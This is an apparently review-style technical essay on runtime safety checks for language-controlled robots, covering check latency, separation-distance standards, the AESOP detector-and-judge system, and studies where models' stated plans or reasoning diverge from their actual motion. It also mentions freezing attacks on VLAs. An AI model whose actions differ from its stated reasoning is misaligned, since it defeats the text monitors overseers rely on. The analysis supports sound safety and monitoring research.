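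### What simulation leaves out

Most of these tests contain no people. Fan and colleagues describe their scenes as human-free and say that detecting burns, spills or closeness to a person would require additional signals. Lyu and colleagues leave interaction with people to future work, and their "collaborative" category refers only to two robot arms working together. Cui and colleagues do simulate people, but acknowledge that the simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones.

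Simulators can also hide the delays that matter most here, because a standard simulator pauses while the model computes its next action. Suppose the example robot's fast module takes 0.1 seconds to respond to a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second. The hand would travel 16 centimetres in that time in a real kitchen, but it doesn't move in a simulator that pauses, so a model ten times slower gets the same score. The simulated robot can still react late because it is carrying out an old chunk, but not because of computing time. Cui and colleagues list hardware latency among the things their benchmark can't fully capture. Collision rates with moving hands could therefore be higher on a real robot with the same model.

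Other simplifications could make the rates too high or too low. A real cup may slip or deform differently from a simulated one, and a contact of 0.1 newtons may count as a violation without harming anything.

### Evidence from physical robots

The physical evidence in these papers is mostly anecdotal. Fan and colleagues labelled videos from a small pilot with a real SO-101 arm, an inexpensive tabletop robot, and found unsafe successes. Cui and colleagues asked a real arm controlled by $\pi_0$ to put a blue bowl on a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm took the direct path and knocked the bottle over, but it went around the bottle when they added a safety filter. The Munich experiments are stronger evidence because they repeated a collision under controlled conditions. When the gaps between inferences were long, the arm hit a person's hand every time.

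*Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel sued Figure, the maker of Helix, in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, alleges that Figure dismissed him that September because he had warned its executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the case, the filing claims that Figure 02, a commercial humanoid, produced more than enough force to do this during testing.

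Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep into a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" the safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. These articles describe the case when it was filed, before a court had tested either account.

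Even if the refrigerator story is accurate, it is weak evidence about the gap between text and motion. Thubron doesn't say what the robot was told to do, which layer failed or how quickly the accident happened. The fault could have been in a motor or its controller, without involving a language model. The claim is relevant to how much harm such a robot could do, but not to how often.

Calculating an injury rate would require counts of incidents and of hours worked near people. Thubron reports that Figure expects to have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. If each worked one hour a day and injured someone once every 10,000 hours, they would cause about 20 injuries a day. The *SAFESTAGE* runs, across all three kinds of instruction, total fewer than 900 simulated hours. A test of that length can expose common mistakes, but it would probably miss an accident that rare.

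## Would a faster text check catch these dangers?

Checking the text more often helps with only one of the three ways a text check can fail, which is that the check comes too late to prevent the harm. The text may also be too coarse, so that the same words describe both a safe motion and a dangerous one. Or it may not be binding, so that the arm does something other than what the words describe.

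A faster check alone would not fix even the problem of lateness. On the example robot, a check that ran 100 times a second would process each phrase about 100 times before the next one arrived, and if it depended only on the words, it would give the same result every time. The slow module would have to speed up as well. If the check and the slow module both took no time, the worst-case reaction time through new text would fall from 1.9 seconds to the fast module's own 0.6 seconds. That is fast enough when somebody has just taken the cup the robot is reaching for, but too slow to protect a finger in a closing gripper.

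### Words that fit both a safe and an unsafe motion

"Pick up the knife" describes both a path that keeps the blade over the table and one that sweeps it past somebody's forearm. The phrase doesn't specify speed, grip force, or who is nearby. A check that receives only the phrase must approve both paths or refuse both. If 2 percent of the robot's attempts to pick up a knife are dangerous, the check must either allow them all or block the safe 98 percent too.

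In the Munich experiments, the task description was also the same whether the arm avoided the person's hand or hit it.

More detailed language could help, but it can still miss small movements. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and Stanford, tested it as a way to improve task success rather than safety. The robot first predicts a "language motion" such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", then predicts its action from that phrase, the task and the image. A program wrote the training phrases from the robot's recorded movements, producing more than 2,500 different phrases without human labelling. The program left out movements below a set size, so a slight drift toward a hand would not appear in the words.

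Larger differences can be missing from the text too. Belkhale and colleagues point out that "move arm forward" conveys neither the speed nor the exact direction. In one trial, the arm moved toward a napkin dispenser under this instruction. In another, it also angled downward and turned its gripper to avoid hitting a cereal dispenser. The researchers count this flexibility as a strength, and it does help the robot finish tasks. But the text didn't change when the robot avoided the collision, and it would have been the same if the robot had hit the dispenser.

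The phrases narrow down the motion. On recorded kitchen tasks, the mean squared error of the predicted actions was 30.2 for RT-2, which uses no such phrases, and 17.9 for RT-H when given the correct phrase. More than half of the error remained, although some of that presumably comes from ordinary variation between demonstrations.

Predicting the phrase takes a second run of the model, which doubles the inference time. RT-H is the same size as RT-2, so it would run at half RT-2's rate, or 0.5 to 1.5 predictions a second. To avoid this, Belkhale and colleagues have the model predict each phrase one step early, while it computes the current action. This restores the speed, but every action then follows a phrase based on the previous image. They also say that finer phrases guide the action better but are harder to predict correctly, a trade-off that faster hardware doesn't remove.

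Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, go further and write the movements themselves as text. Their model produces a subtask, then a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then commands such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". A program that knew where the gripper and a person's hand were could calculate whether 4.2 centimetres was too far. But it would be checking a motor command written in words, and it would need the hand's position from a source other than the text. The commands also describe only changes in the gripper's position, so they would omit a turn of the wrist that swings a blade.

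This very detailed text can still be out of date, because the model writes all the subtasks from the first image and keeps that list for the whole task. After each cycle of actions, a separate VLM decides only whether to retry the current subtask or go on to the next.

Longer text also takes longer to produce, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) timed two robot models built on the same two-billion-parameter VLM. A phrase naming the next subtask took 66 to 120 milliseconds. A description of the scene with a plan took about 350, so the action came 495 milliseconds after the observation instead of 147. That robot needed a new chunk every 250 milliseconds, so the longer text made it miss its deadline.

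More detailed text tends to arrive later because it takes longer to write. If a model wrote out all 175 numbers in a half-second chunk for a Hi Robot arm, at two tokens per number and 100 tokens a second, the text would take 3.5 seconds to write, seven times as long as the motion it described.

### What a check gains from images

A check that also receives a recent camera image can catch outdated phrases and refuse "pick up the knife" while somebody's arm is on the table. This is a large improvement on reading words alone, but the image shows where things are, not where the robot's arm is about to go. The check has to either guess the path or refuse whenever a person is close, and refusing every time would prevent the robot from handing anyone a cup.

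*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a runtime check that also predicts what the arm will do. The robot's model writes a text plan, then generates ten candidate action sequences. A simulator predicts the result of each, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM, judges whether that result fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

To save time, GPT-4o receives only the text, the first image of the task and the predicted final image. It can reject a sequence that puts the wrong object in the basket, but the final image may look the same whether the arm went around a person's forearm or bumped into it. Intermediate images would help but require more computation. With ten candidates, the process takes 347 milliseconds in simulated tasks, where a copy of the simulator supplies the predictions. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings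 or a digital copy of the room. Wu and colleagues also warn that the VLM can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, and scenes where something blocks the view. A finger caught behind a cup could involve both problems.

### Does the arm follow the words?

A timely, detailed phrase is still little use to a check if the fast module ignores it. Two-layer robots usually learn their words and their actions separately, a problem Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) address in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*. They trained a scoring model to judge how well a subtask phrase fits an image and a short trajectory. Their robot model then generates several pairs of phrase and trajectory for the same situation and learns to prefer the best pairs and avoid the worst.

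This training updates only the VLM that writes the phrases. It can make the phrases describe the motion more accurately, but it doesn't train the arm to follow them, and nothing compares the phrases with the motion while the robot is running.

The study gives no rate of mismatches, but it reports almost the same trajectory error with human-written phrases (0.043) as with generated ones (0.045 to 0.046). Wulff and colleagues conclude that the generated phrases are useful to the fast module. However, the errors would also be similar if the module made little use of any phrase, especially since it also receives the overall instruction. Even with the human-written phrases, the cosine similarity between the predicted and demonstrated trajectories was about −0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With predictions that poor, the comparison can't show whether the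 text controls the motion.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They gave VLAs trained on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks either no instruction or an instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

| Model | Success with the usual instruction | Success with no instruction | Given a different task, did the new one | Given a different task, did the old one |
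|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three models did the familiar task far more often than the one they were asked to do, probably because each training scene came with only a few tasks, so the image was usually enough to predict the right actions. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20 to 40 percent. *LangForce* (2026) found a similar pattern on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, where a model that never received an instruction succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for one that did.

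These experiments changed the user's instruction, not a subtask written by a slow module, and used scenes that strongly suggested another task. But a text check could easily have to intervene in such a scene. If the check replaces "pick up the mug" with "move away from the mug" when the gripper is a few centimetres from the handle, the image still suggests picking up the mug.

Fang and colleagues partly corrected the problem by computing the actions twice, with and without the text, and exaggerating the difference:

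$$a = a_{\text{no text}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{no text}})$$

An $\omega$ above 1 gives the words more influence. The best version raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on the new instructions from 13.2 to 21.7 percent. A safety check could measure the same difference and treat a result near zero as a warning, since it suggests that changing the phrase won't change the motion much.

### When the stated plan and the motion disagree

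Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, so we can compare the two. In Wu and colleagues' simulated tests, the written plans were correct on all the familiar tasks, and most failures happened because the robot's actions didn't follow the plan. In one case, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese. A text check would have approved those plans no matter how fast it ran.

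The clearest mismatch rates come from self-driving cars. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared the manoeuvre a model stated with the path it planned in about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany. Across six versions of the model, the two were consistent in 51.6 to 82.5 percent of cases, so about one in six to almost one in two were mismatched. The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged consistency, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 83 of 94 examples of this comparison.

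They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, a model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. But for three of the four models tested, the planned path was appropriate to the hazard more often than the text was. Even the best model's text was appropriate in only 18.2 percent of cases. The tests used artificial images and planned paths rather than actual driving, but they suggest that a text check could miss real danger and also raise alarms about safe motions.

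Text that matches a robot's motion doesn't prove that the text caused the motion. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can compute its actions without using its stated reasoning and still write an explanation that fits them. To test whether the text affects the motion, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA called DeepThinkVLA an instruction that named the wrong object, but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the right one. The correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, which is good evidence that text can constrain the model's actions. Success remained 38 points below normal, even though they chose ten tasks in which only language identifies the goal, where text should matter most.

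*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises another finding from the same line of work, that DeepThinkVLA's actions responded to the names of objects but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. If other models behave the same way, a text check could probably redirect a robot with "use the other cup" but not with "keep the blade to the left of her arm". That would be a serious limitation, because many of the fast dangers depend on how the arm moves, not which object it moves.

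Designers also have a practical reason to keep the text from controlling the robot's actions, which is speed. Lu and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning but prevented the part that generates actions from reading the current text. It succeeded about as often as a version that read the text (72.9 against 73.5 percent on a demanding version of LIBERO), and its actions were ready 3.4 times sooner. A version trained without reasoning scored 67.6 percent, so learning to write the text had helped even though the part that generates actions never read it. In such a robot, correcting the current text has no effect on the current chunk of actions, so a text check would need a separate way to stop the arm.

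### What can be read from a latent vector?

Helix and GR00T N1 produce no new words between instructions, so a faster text check would have nothing new to read. It could still check the instruction before the robot starts. But an instruction to unload the dishwasher covers both the plates and the knives, so it is even less specific than a subtask.

Engineers could also train a detector on the vectors. They would record vectors from many scenes, label each scene by whether, say, a person was within the arm's reach, and train a small network to predict the label. The detector could run every time the slow module refreshes the vector.

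Such a detector can find only what the vector contains. The slow module learned to pass on whatever helps the fast module reproduce demonstrations, so if those demonstrations included no bystanders, the vector may carry little about them. Finding a bystander in the vector wouldn't show that the arm will avoid that person. Helix's fast module also uses newer images, so the same vector can lead to different motions. The detector would need retraining whenever an update to the slow module changed what the vector's numbers mean. *When Reasoning Helps Action* uses a related idea in models that do write text. An extra output estimates whether the reasoning will turn out to be correct before the model has finished writing it, which can give an early warning about the reasoning but not about the motion.

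The remaining option is to have the model describe what it is doing in words while the arm moves. Lu and colleagues suggest this for safety-critical uses such as driving but leave it to future work. Their formula for text written during motion gives the cost:

$$T = T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{text}} - T_{\text{motion}})$$

Based on the LIBERO timings, describing every chunk would delay each one by about 100 milliseconds, from 147 to 147 + (348 − 250) = 245 milliseconds. The arm would finish each chunk before its description was ready. The description could also disagree with the motion, as the driving models' text did.

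### What text checks do well

If someone asks for water and the robot's language layer outputs "pick up the bleach", a text check can block the command before the arm moves. A force limit or balance controller can't detect this kind of error.

People can also read and correct the text. Trinh and colleagues note that models may reason in text, predicted images or latent states, but people can read or rewrite only the text. They cite an earlier system, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, whose success on its hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 percent when researchers used human feedback to rewrite its reasoning. RT-H succeeded almost every time on eight difficult kitchen tasks when a person could replace its phrases with corrections such as "move arm left".

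RT-H's phrases came from the recorded movements, so the words matched the motion throughout its training data. This is probably partly why the arm followed corrections so well. Designers could train a robot the same way on phrases such as "let go" and "back away", then test whether it obeys them in scenes that suggest a different action.

Spoken corrections can also reduce the delay, since Hi Robot starts its slow module as soon as the user speaks. On the example robot, the motion would then change 0.4 to 0.9 seconds after the words arrived, if the fast module followed the new phrase. But somebody has to notice the danger and finish speaking first, which can easily take another second. The correction would still come soon enough to stop the robot from pouring the bleach, but too late to protect a hand that is already under the gripper.

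## What does it cost to wait for a safety check?

Any check on the robot's language takes time, and the designer has to decide what the arm does meanwhile. The simplest design keeps the arm still until the next step passes the check, which loses working time. Another lets the arm move and stops it if the step fails the check, but the arm travels some distance before it stops. A more elaborate design lets the robot move during the check only in ways that leave a safe retreat available, which makes it somewhat slower and takes a lot of planning.

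### Standing still until the answer arrives

If a check takes $c$ seconds and the motion it approves lasts $D$ seconds, the arm stands still for this share of its time:

$$\frac{c}{c+D}$$

The table below applies the formula to three checks. SEAL, which predicts the results of ten candidate motions, takes about 0.35 seconds. The two longer times come from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024). They are average response times for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over a network when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

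| Time per check | Approval for every 0.5 s chunk | Approval for every 2 s skill | Approval for every 19 s step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s (SEAL) | 41% | 15% | 2% |
| 3.1 s (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 86% | 61% | 14% |
| 18.9 s (GPT-4) | 97% | 90% | 50% |

A typical skill in Hi Robot lasts two seconds, and an average step lasts 19 seconds when *τ0-VLA* cleans a room. Waiting for a check adds relatively little delay when each approval covers a long motion, but the approval can be 19 seconds old by the end of the step, and a child can walk in during that time. Approval in advance works for dangers that are visible before the arm moves, such as the bleach bottle, but not for a hand that appears afterwards.

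Standing still can also be dangerous. A robot that pauses with a kettle tilted keeps pouring.

### Moving while the check runs

Factories already let arms move while sensors monitor the area around them. In the workplaces described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner covers a protective field near the arm and a warning field around it. The arm runs at its nominal speed while the warning field is empty and stops when somebody enters the protective field. In between, its speed depends on the person's distance $d$:

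$$v = v_{\text{nominal}}\;\frac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0}$$

Here $d_0$ is the boundary of the protective field and $d_1$ is the boundary of the warning field. With boundaries at 1 and 3 metres, an arm with a nominal speed of 1 metre per second slows to 0.5 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away.

The protective field must be large enough for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. Safety engineers call the required gap the protective separation distance. For an arm that brakes at a constant rate, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives it as

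$$S_p = v_h\left(T + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r\,T + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed toward the arm, $v_r$ the arm's speed toward the person, $a$ the braking rate and $T$ the reaction time. The person keeps walking during both the reaction and the braking, which gives the first term. The arm travels at full speed during the reaction and then slows down, which gives the next two. $C$ covers uncertainty in the measurements.

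According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), the rule assumes a person moves at 1.6 metres per second if nobody measures their speed. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the example robot takes 1.9 seconds to react if it must wait for new text, and 0.6 seconds if the fast module reacts alone. A separate fast stop might take 0.1 seconds.

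| Reaction time | Person's movement | Arm's movement before braking | Arm's movement while braking | Gap needed, without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | 3.44 m | 0.95 m | 0.06 m | 4.45 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.36 m | 0.30 m | 0.06 m | 1.72 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.56 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.67 m |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 21 centimetres to the clear space the robot needs, and most of that is the distance the person walks in that time. If a text check were the only thing that could stop the arm, the clear space would have to be longer than many kitchens. Better brakes would hardly help, because even an arm that stopped instantly after the check would need about 4 metres.

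The allowances in $C$ increase the gap further. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists them separately: how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, the error in the person's measured position, and the error in the robot's.

A designer must put the worst-case delay into the formula, not the average. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* states that, under the general standards for safety-related control systems, the distances must reflect worst-case execution times, sensor update rates and possible hardware faults. A language model that usually answers in 0.3 seconds but sometimes takes 3 seconds therefore counts as a 3-second check. If the model runs in the cloud, it may be impossible to state a worst case.

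### What the standards require, and where they apply

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of that specification and turned its recommendations into requirements. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely share a space with an arm depends on the whole application, including the tool, the task and the room.

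A related standard, ISO 13855, governs how far from a machine a sensor such as a light curtain must stand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses it in the form

$$S = K\,T + C$$

where $T$ is the total stopping time and $K$ is 1.6 metres per second for a walking body or 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. For the 2024 edition, the trade site Motion and Mechatronics gives $S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z$, with a minimum of 100 millimetres. The edition splits the allowances differently but still multiplies approach speed by stopping time, so a slow check is just as expensive. If we use the faster hand speed in the earlier formula, the three gaps grow to 5.31, 2.06 and 0.81 metres.

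ISO 10218 does not require any of these distances in a home. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover household products or service robots that the public can approach. Part 2 assumes a workplace where the public has little or no access and everyone present is a working adult. For a household robot, the rule can be used to estimate the effect of a delay, but it is not a legal limit, and its assumed walking speed may be too low for a running child.

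People can work much closer to an arm when fast sensors track them continuously. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position a person could reach before the robot stops. The arm can keep moving as long as it stays out of those positions, even with somebody about 0.2 metres away. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in an eighth of a second, which is too little time to involve a language model in stopping the arm.

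A worked example in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a similar gap, 0.236 metres, for an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. That gap looks too small, because the example assumes the arm can stop from its top speed of 5 metres per second within 5 centimetres. Braking steadily from that speed in 100 milliseconds would take 25 centimetres, which raises the gap to about 0.44 metres, before any allowance for errors in locating the person.

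### The same delay as a speed limit

In a small room the gap is fixed, so the designer has to reduce the arm's speed instead. If a person is standing still at distance $S$, the fastest speed from which the arm can stop in time is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2aS} - aT$$

With somebody walking toward the arm, the formula becomes

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2aS} - aT - v_h$$

Both versions leave out $C$. For a gap of half a metre and the same braking rate as before, they give these limits:

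| Reaction time | Person standing still | Person walking toward the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | 0.25 m/s | arm must already be still |
| 0.6 s | 0.65 m/s | arm must already be still |
| 0.1 s | 1.23 m/s | 0.34 m/s |

Moving a mug one metre would take about 4 seconds at the lowest of these speeds, 0.25 metres per second, and 0.8 seconds at the highest. The lowest speed happens to be the limit that ISO 10218 sets for its "reduced speed" function, according to Hartmann and colleagues. So a robot that relies on text to stop could work near a motionless person at a speed that industry already treats as slow.

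The limit in the last column is stricter. A walking person crosses half a metre in 0.31 seconds, so a robot that takes longer than that to react can't satisfy the rule at any speed. The example robot takes at least 0.4 seconds to respond through text, so it can't satisfy the rule that way.

### Keeping a retreat open

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues presented AESOP, a more sophisticated system for handling a slow check. They treat the language model's delay as part of the control problem and prove what follows from it. They developed AESOP mainly for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which can't simply stop in midair while it waits for the model's output.

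AESOP first detects that something is unusual and only then works out whether it matters. The fast detector starts with a list of visible objects, such as "a drone on the red box", and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the current embedding $e_t$ with embeddings $e_i$ stored from earlier, trouble-free operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

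$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

which is low if at least one stored scene closely resembles the present one. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In most of the tests, the researchers set the threshold so that 95 percent of the stored scenes, each compared with all the others, fell below it.

An alarm triggers a slower check by a language model, which receives a description of the scene and a list of possible recoveries. The model either clears the robot to carry on or selects a recovery, such as landing in a field. AESOP assumes that the answer arrives within a fixed number of time steps, $K$.

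The planner makes that wait safe. Several times a second, it predicts the robot's motion a few seconds ahead and calculates one normal route and a retreat to each available recovery region. Two conditions tie the routes together. With $u$ for the command at each step, route 0 for the normal one, and $i$ and $j$ for any two retreats, they are

$$u^{0}_{t} = u^{i}_{t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^{i}_{t+k} = u^{j}_{t+k}\quad\text{for } k \text{ up to } K$$

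Under the first condition, every retreat starts with the next step of the normal route, so taking that step never rules out a retreat. Under the second, all the retreats are identical until the judge's deadline. After an alarm, the robot can therefore start to retreat before its destination is decided.

In one demonstration, a real quadrotor was about to land on a red box and could instead land on a blue box or hover in a holding area. When the detector flagged another drone on the red box, the quadrotor pulled back along a path that kept both alternatives available. The judge then chose the blue box, or the holding area when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor also set off the detector, but the judge classified it as harmless, so the quadrotor slowed down for a few seconds and then landed as planned.

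### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot never violates the limits given to the planner and that at least one recovery always remains possible. They also prove that the robot takes at most $T+1$ steps after the alarm to reach whichever recovery region the judge chooses, where $T$ is the length of the planning horizon.

The proof assumes that at least one retreat exists at the start and that the robot can stay inside each recovery region indefinitely, as a landed drone can. It also assumes that the planner's model predicts the robot's motion correctly and that the judge answers within $K$ steps.

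The real drone didn't satisfy these assumptions perfectly. Its model left out the cushion of air that builds up under a drone near a surface, and the tracking system had a blind spot above the blue box, so the drone jumped upward before it landed. The researchers set the deadline $K$ at 4.3 seconds because 95 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 500 queries arrived within that time. No answer was late in the flight demonstrations, but at that rate one in twenty would be. The researchers leave what the robot should do after a missed deadline to future work.

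The proof also doesn't cover whether the detector will notice a hazard or whether the judge will choose well. For example, the robot could reach the chosen landing site as guaranteed when people are standing on it.

### The test in 500 simulated flights

To measure how much planning for the delay matters, Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two simpler planners that used the same detector and judge. They simulated 500 flights in which a serious anomaly appeared at random between 1 and 4 seconds after the start. The judge took up to 1.5 seconds to answer, the planning horizon was 4 seconds, and the drone had four possible landing areas.

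| Planner | Retreats available before the alarm | Allows for the judge's delay | Reached the chosen landing area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | no | no | 15% |
| Fallback-safe | yes | no | 23% |
| AESOP | yes | yes | 100% |

The proof predicts AESOP's perfect score in a simulation that meets its assumptions, so the score isn't independent evidence of safety. The fallback-safe planner's 23 percent is more informative. That planner always had retreats ready, but it carried on as normal until the judge answered. In one flight, it had routes to two grassy fields when the alarm went off. While the judge was working, the drone flew on and the planner switched to landing areas several metres away. The drone crashed after the judge chose a field it could no longer reach.

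If a robot arm keeps moving while a text check runs, the result can be out of date when it arrives. The check might return "put the pot back on the stove" after the arm has carried the pot past the point where it can safely turn back.

A slow safety judge needs a faster check ahead of it because, under the separation rule, an arm that keeps moving while it waits for an answer needs a larger gap. AESOP's detector and planner together took about 0.08 seconds and ran about ten times a second, for a reaction time of up to roughly 0.18 seconds. An arm with the earlier speed and brakes would need a gap of about 0.83 metres if it stopped at the first alarm, but about 9.5 metres if it kept its speed until a judge with a 4.3-second deadline answered. This comparison uses average computing times, and no safety authority would accept a detector that misses some hazards as the only protection.

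### Quick judges and good judges

Sinha and colleagues timed the components on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a robot to carry. The two largest models ran in the cloud.

| Component | Job | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | lists the objects in view | 0.025 s |
| MPNet, 110 million parameters | embeds the list | 0.028 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | embeds the list | 0.32 s |
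| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with written reasoning | judges the danger | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | judges the danger | 18.88 s |

GPT-4 took longer on average than the 10 seconds that the real drone's planner looked ahead, so the system could not have used it. But GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a text-only test about an air taxi that meets unusual situations, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89 percent of the dangerous cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 82 and 28 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking GPT-4 to answer immediately, without written reasoning, cut recoveries in harmless cases to 6 percent but lowered the share of dangers caught to 65 percent.

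The judgement is sometimes easy enough that a model can give a short answer without losing accuracy. A similar test was about a warehouse arm sorting objects on a conveyor belt, with hazards such as a leaking bleach bottle. GPT-4 made no mistakes with or without written reasoning, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still stopped the robot in about half of the harmless cases.

These models are several generations old, so the absolute times are out of date. The slow module timed in *When to Ask for Help* writes a one-sentence subgoal in 0.46 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 23 centimetres in that time, compared with 9.4 metres while waiting for GPT-4. However, writing a subgoal quickly is no evidence that a model can judge danger well. The trade-off probably persists in a milder form, because a model that writes out its reasoning produces more words before it answers.

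### False alarms

A threshold that passes 95 percent of ordinary scenes flags the other 5 percent. If the detector checked ten scenes a second and its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. If each alarm led to a 3.1-second wait for the judge, the robot would spend about 61 percent of its time in retreat. Real scenes change little from one tenth of a second to the next, so the errors cluster and there are fewer separate alarms. The drone in the demonstrations queried its judge only occasionally.

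The benefits of combining a detector and a judge are easier to see per subtask. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 subtasks, one of which is dangerous, and its detector flags 95 percent of dangerous scenes and 5 percent of harmless ones, as the Mistral detector did in simulated driving. Assume the judges have the error rates from the air-taxi test.

| Judge | What it checks | Total wait | Harmless subtasks stopped | Chance of catching the dangerous one |
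|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | every subtask | 5.2 hours | 100 | 89% |
| GPT-4 | only flagged subtasks | 16 minutes | 5 | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | every subtask | 52 minutes | 280 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | only flagged subtasks | 2.6 minutes | 14 | 78% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since they combine results from different tests, and the judge would probably stop fewer subtasks if they were ordinary rather than strange. Still, the detector saves hours of waiting while letting slightly more dangers through. The smaller and much faster MPNet detector caught only 69 percent of the hazards in the driving test, so using it would lower the chance of catching the dangerous subtask to about 61 percent, even with GPT-4 as the judge.

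The driving results also depended on a correct list of the objects in view. The best embedding model reached only 70 percent accuracy with OWL-ViT's uncorrected lists, compared with 94 percent after the researchers corrected them. Part of the problem was that OWL-ViT was trained on real photographs, while the test images came from a simulator.

Unfamiliar surroundings cause more false alarms. When Sinha and colleagues removed the stored scenes from the test routes, so the car had no record of the roads it was driving on, the Mistral detector's false alarms rose to 19 percent. With CLIP, a model that embeds the camera image directly without first listing the objects, false alarms rose from 5 percent to 57 percent because it reacted to new-looking streets as well as to strange events.

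A household robot is in a similar position on its first day in a new kitchen. The CLIP result also suggests a risk in building the fast stage from a VLA's latent vectors. Such a detector would be quick because the robot already computes the vectors, but if they also mix what a room looks like with what is happening in it, the detector could raise a false alarm because of new wallpaper.

One simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second alarm, as the Munich detector does before it starts a new inference. If a detector makes 15 comparisons a second and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, requiring two in a row would lengthen the average time between false alarms from 1.3 seconds to 28. The improvement would be smaller if errors clustered. The extra comparison takes 0.07 seconds, which adds 14 centimetres to the distance the separation rule requires.

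False alarms also create a security problem. Li and colleagues list "freezing attacks" among the known threats to VLAs. If a robot stops whenever it sees an object that looks unfamiliar, someone could disable it by leaving one in view.

### From a drone to an arm

A robot arm moving in free space can wait for a safety check more easily than a drone can. From half a metre per second, it can stop in a quarter of a second, within 6 centimetres, and then hold its position until the check is finished. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier work with language models concentrated on robots like this, whose tasks can tolerate long delays. Such an arm needs a quick alarm and a brake, but hardly needs a branching set of fallback plans.

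Once the arm touches something, standing still may no longer be a safe response. If it is pressing on somebody's hand, it has to move away. If it is pouring from a kettle, it has to tilt the kettle back before it stops. If it is helping a person carry a tray, almost any sudden change is risky. The designer would have to define a separate safe state for each situation, and the robot would have to recognise which one applied.

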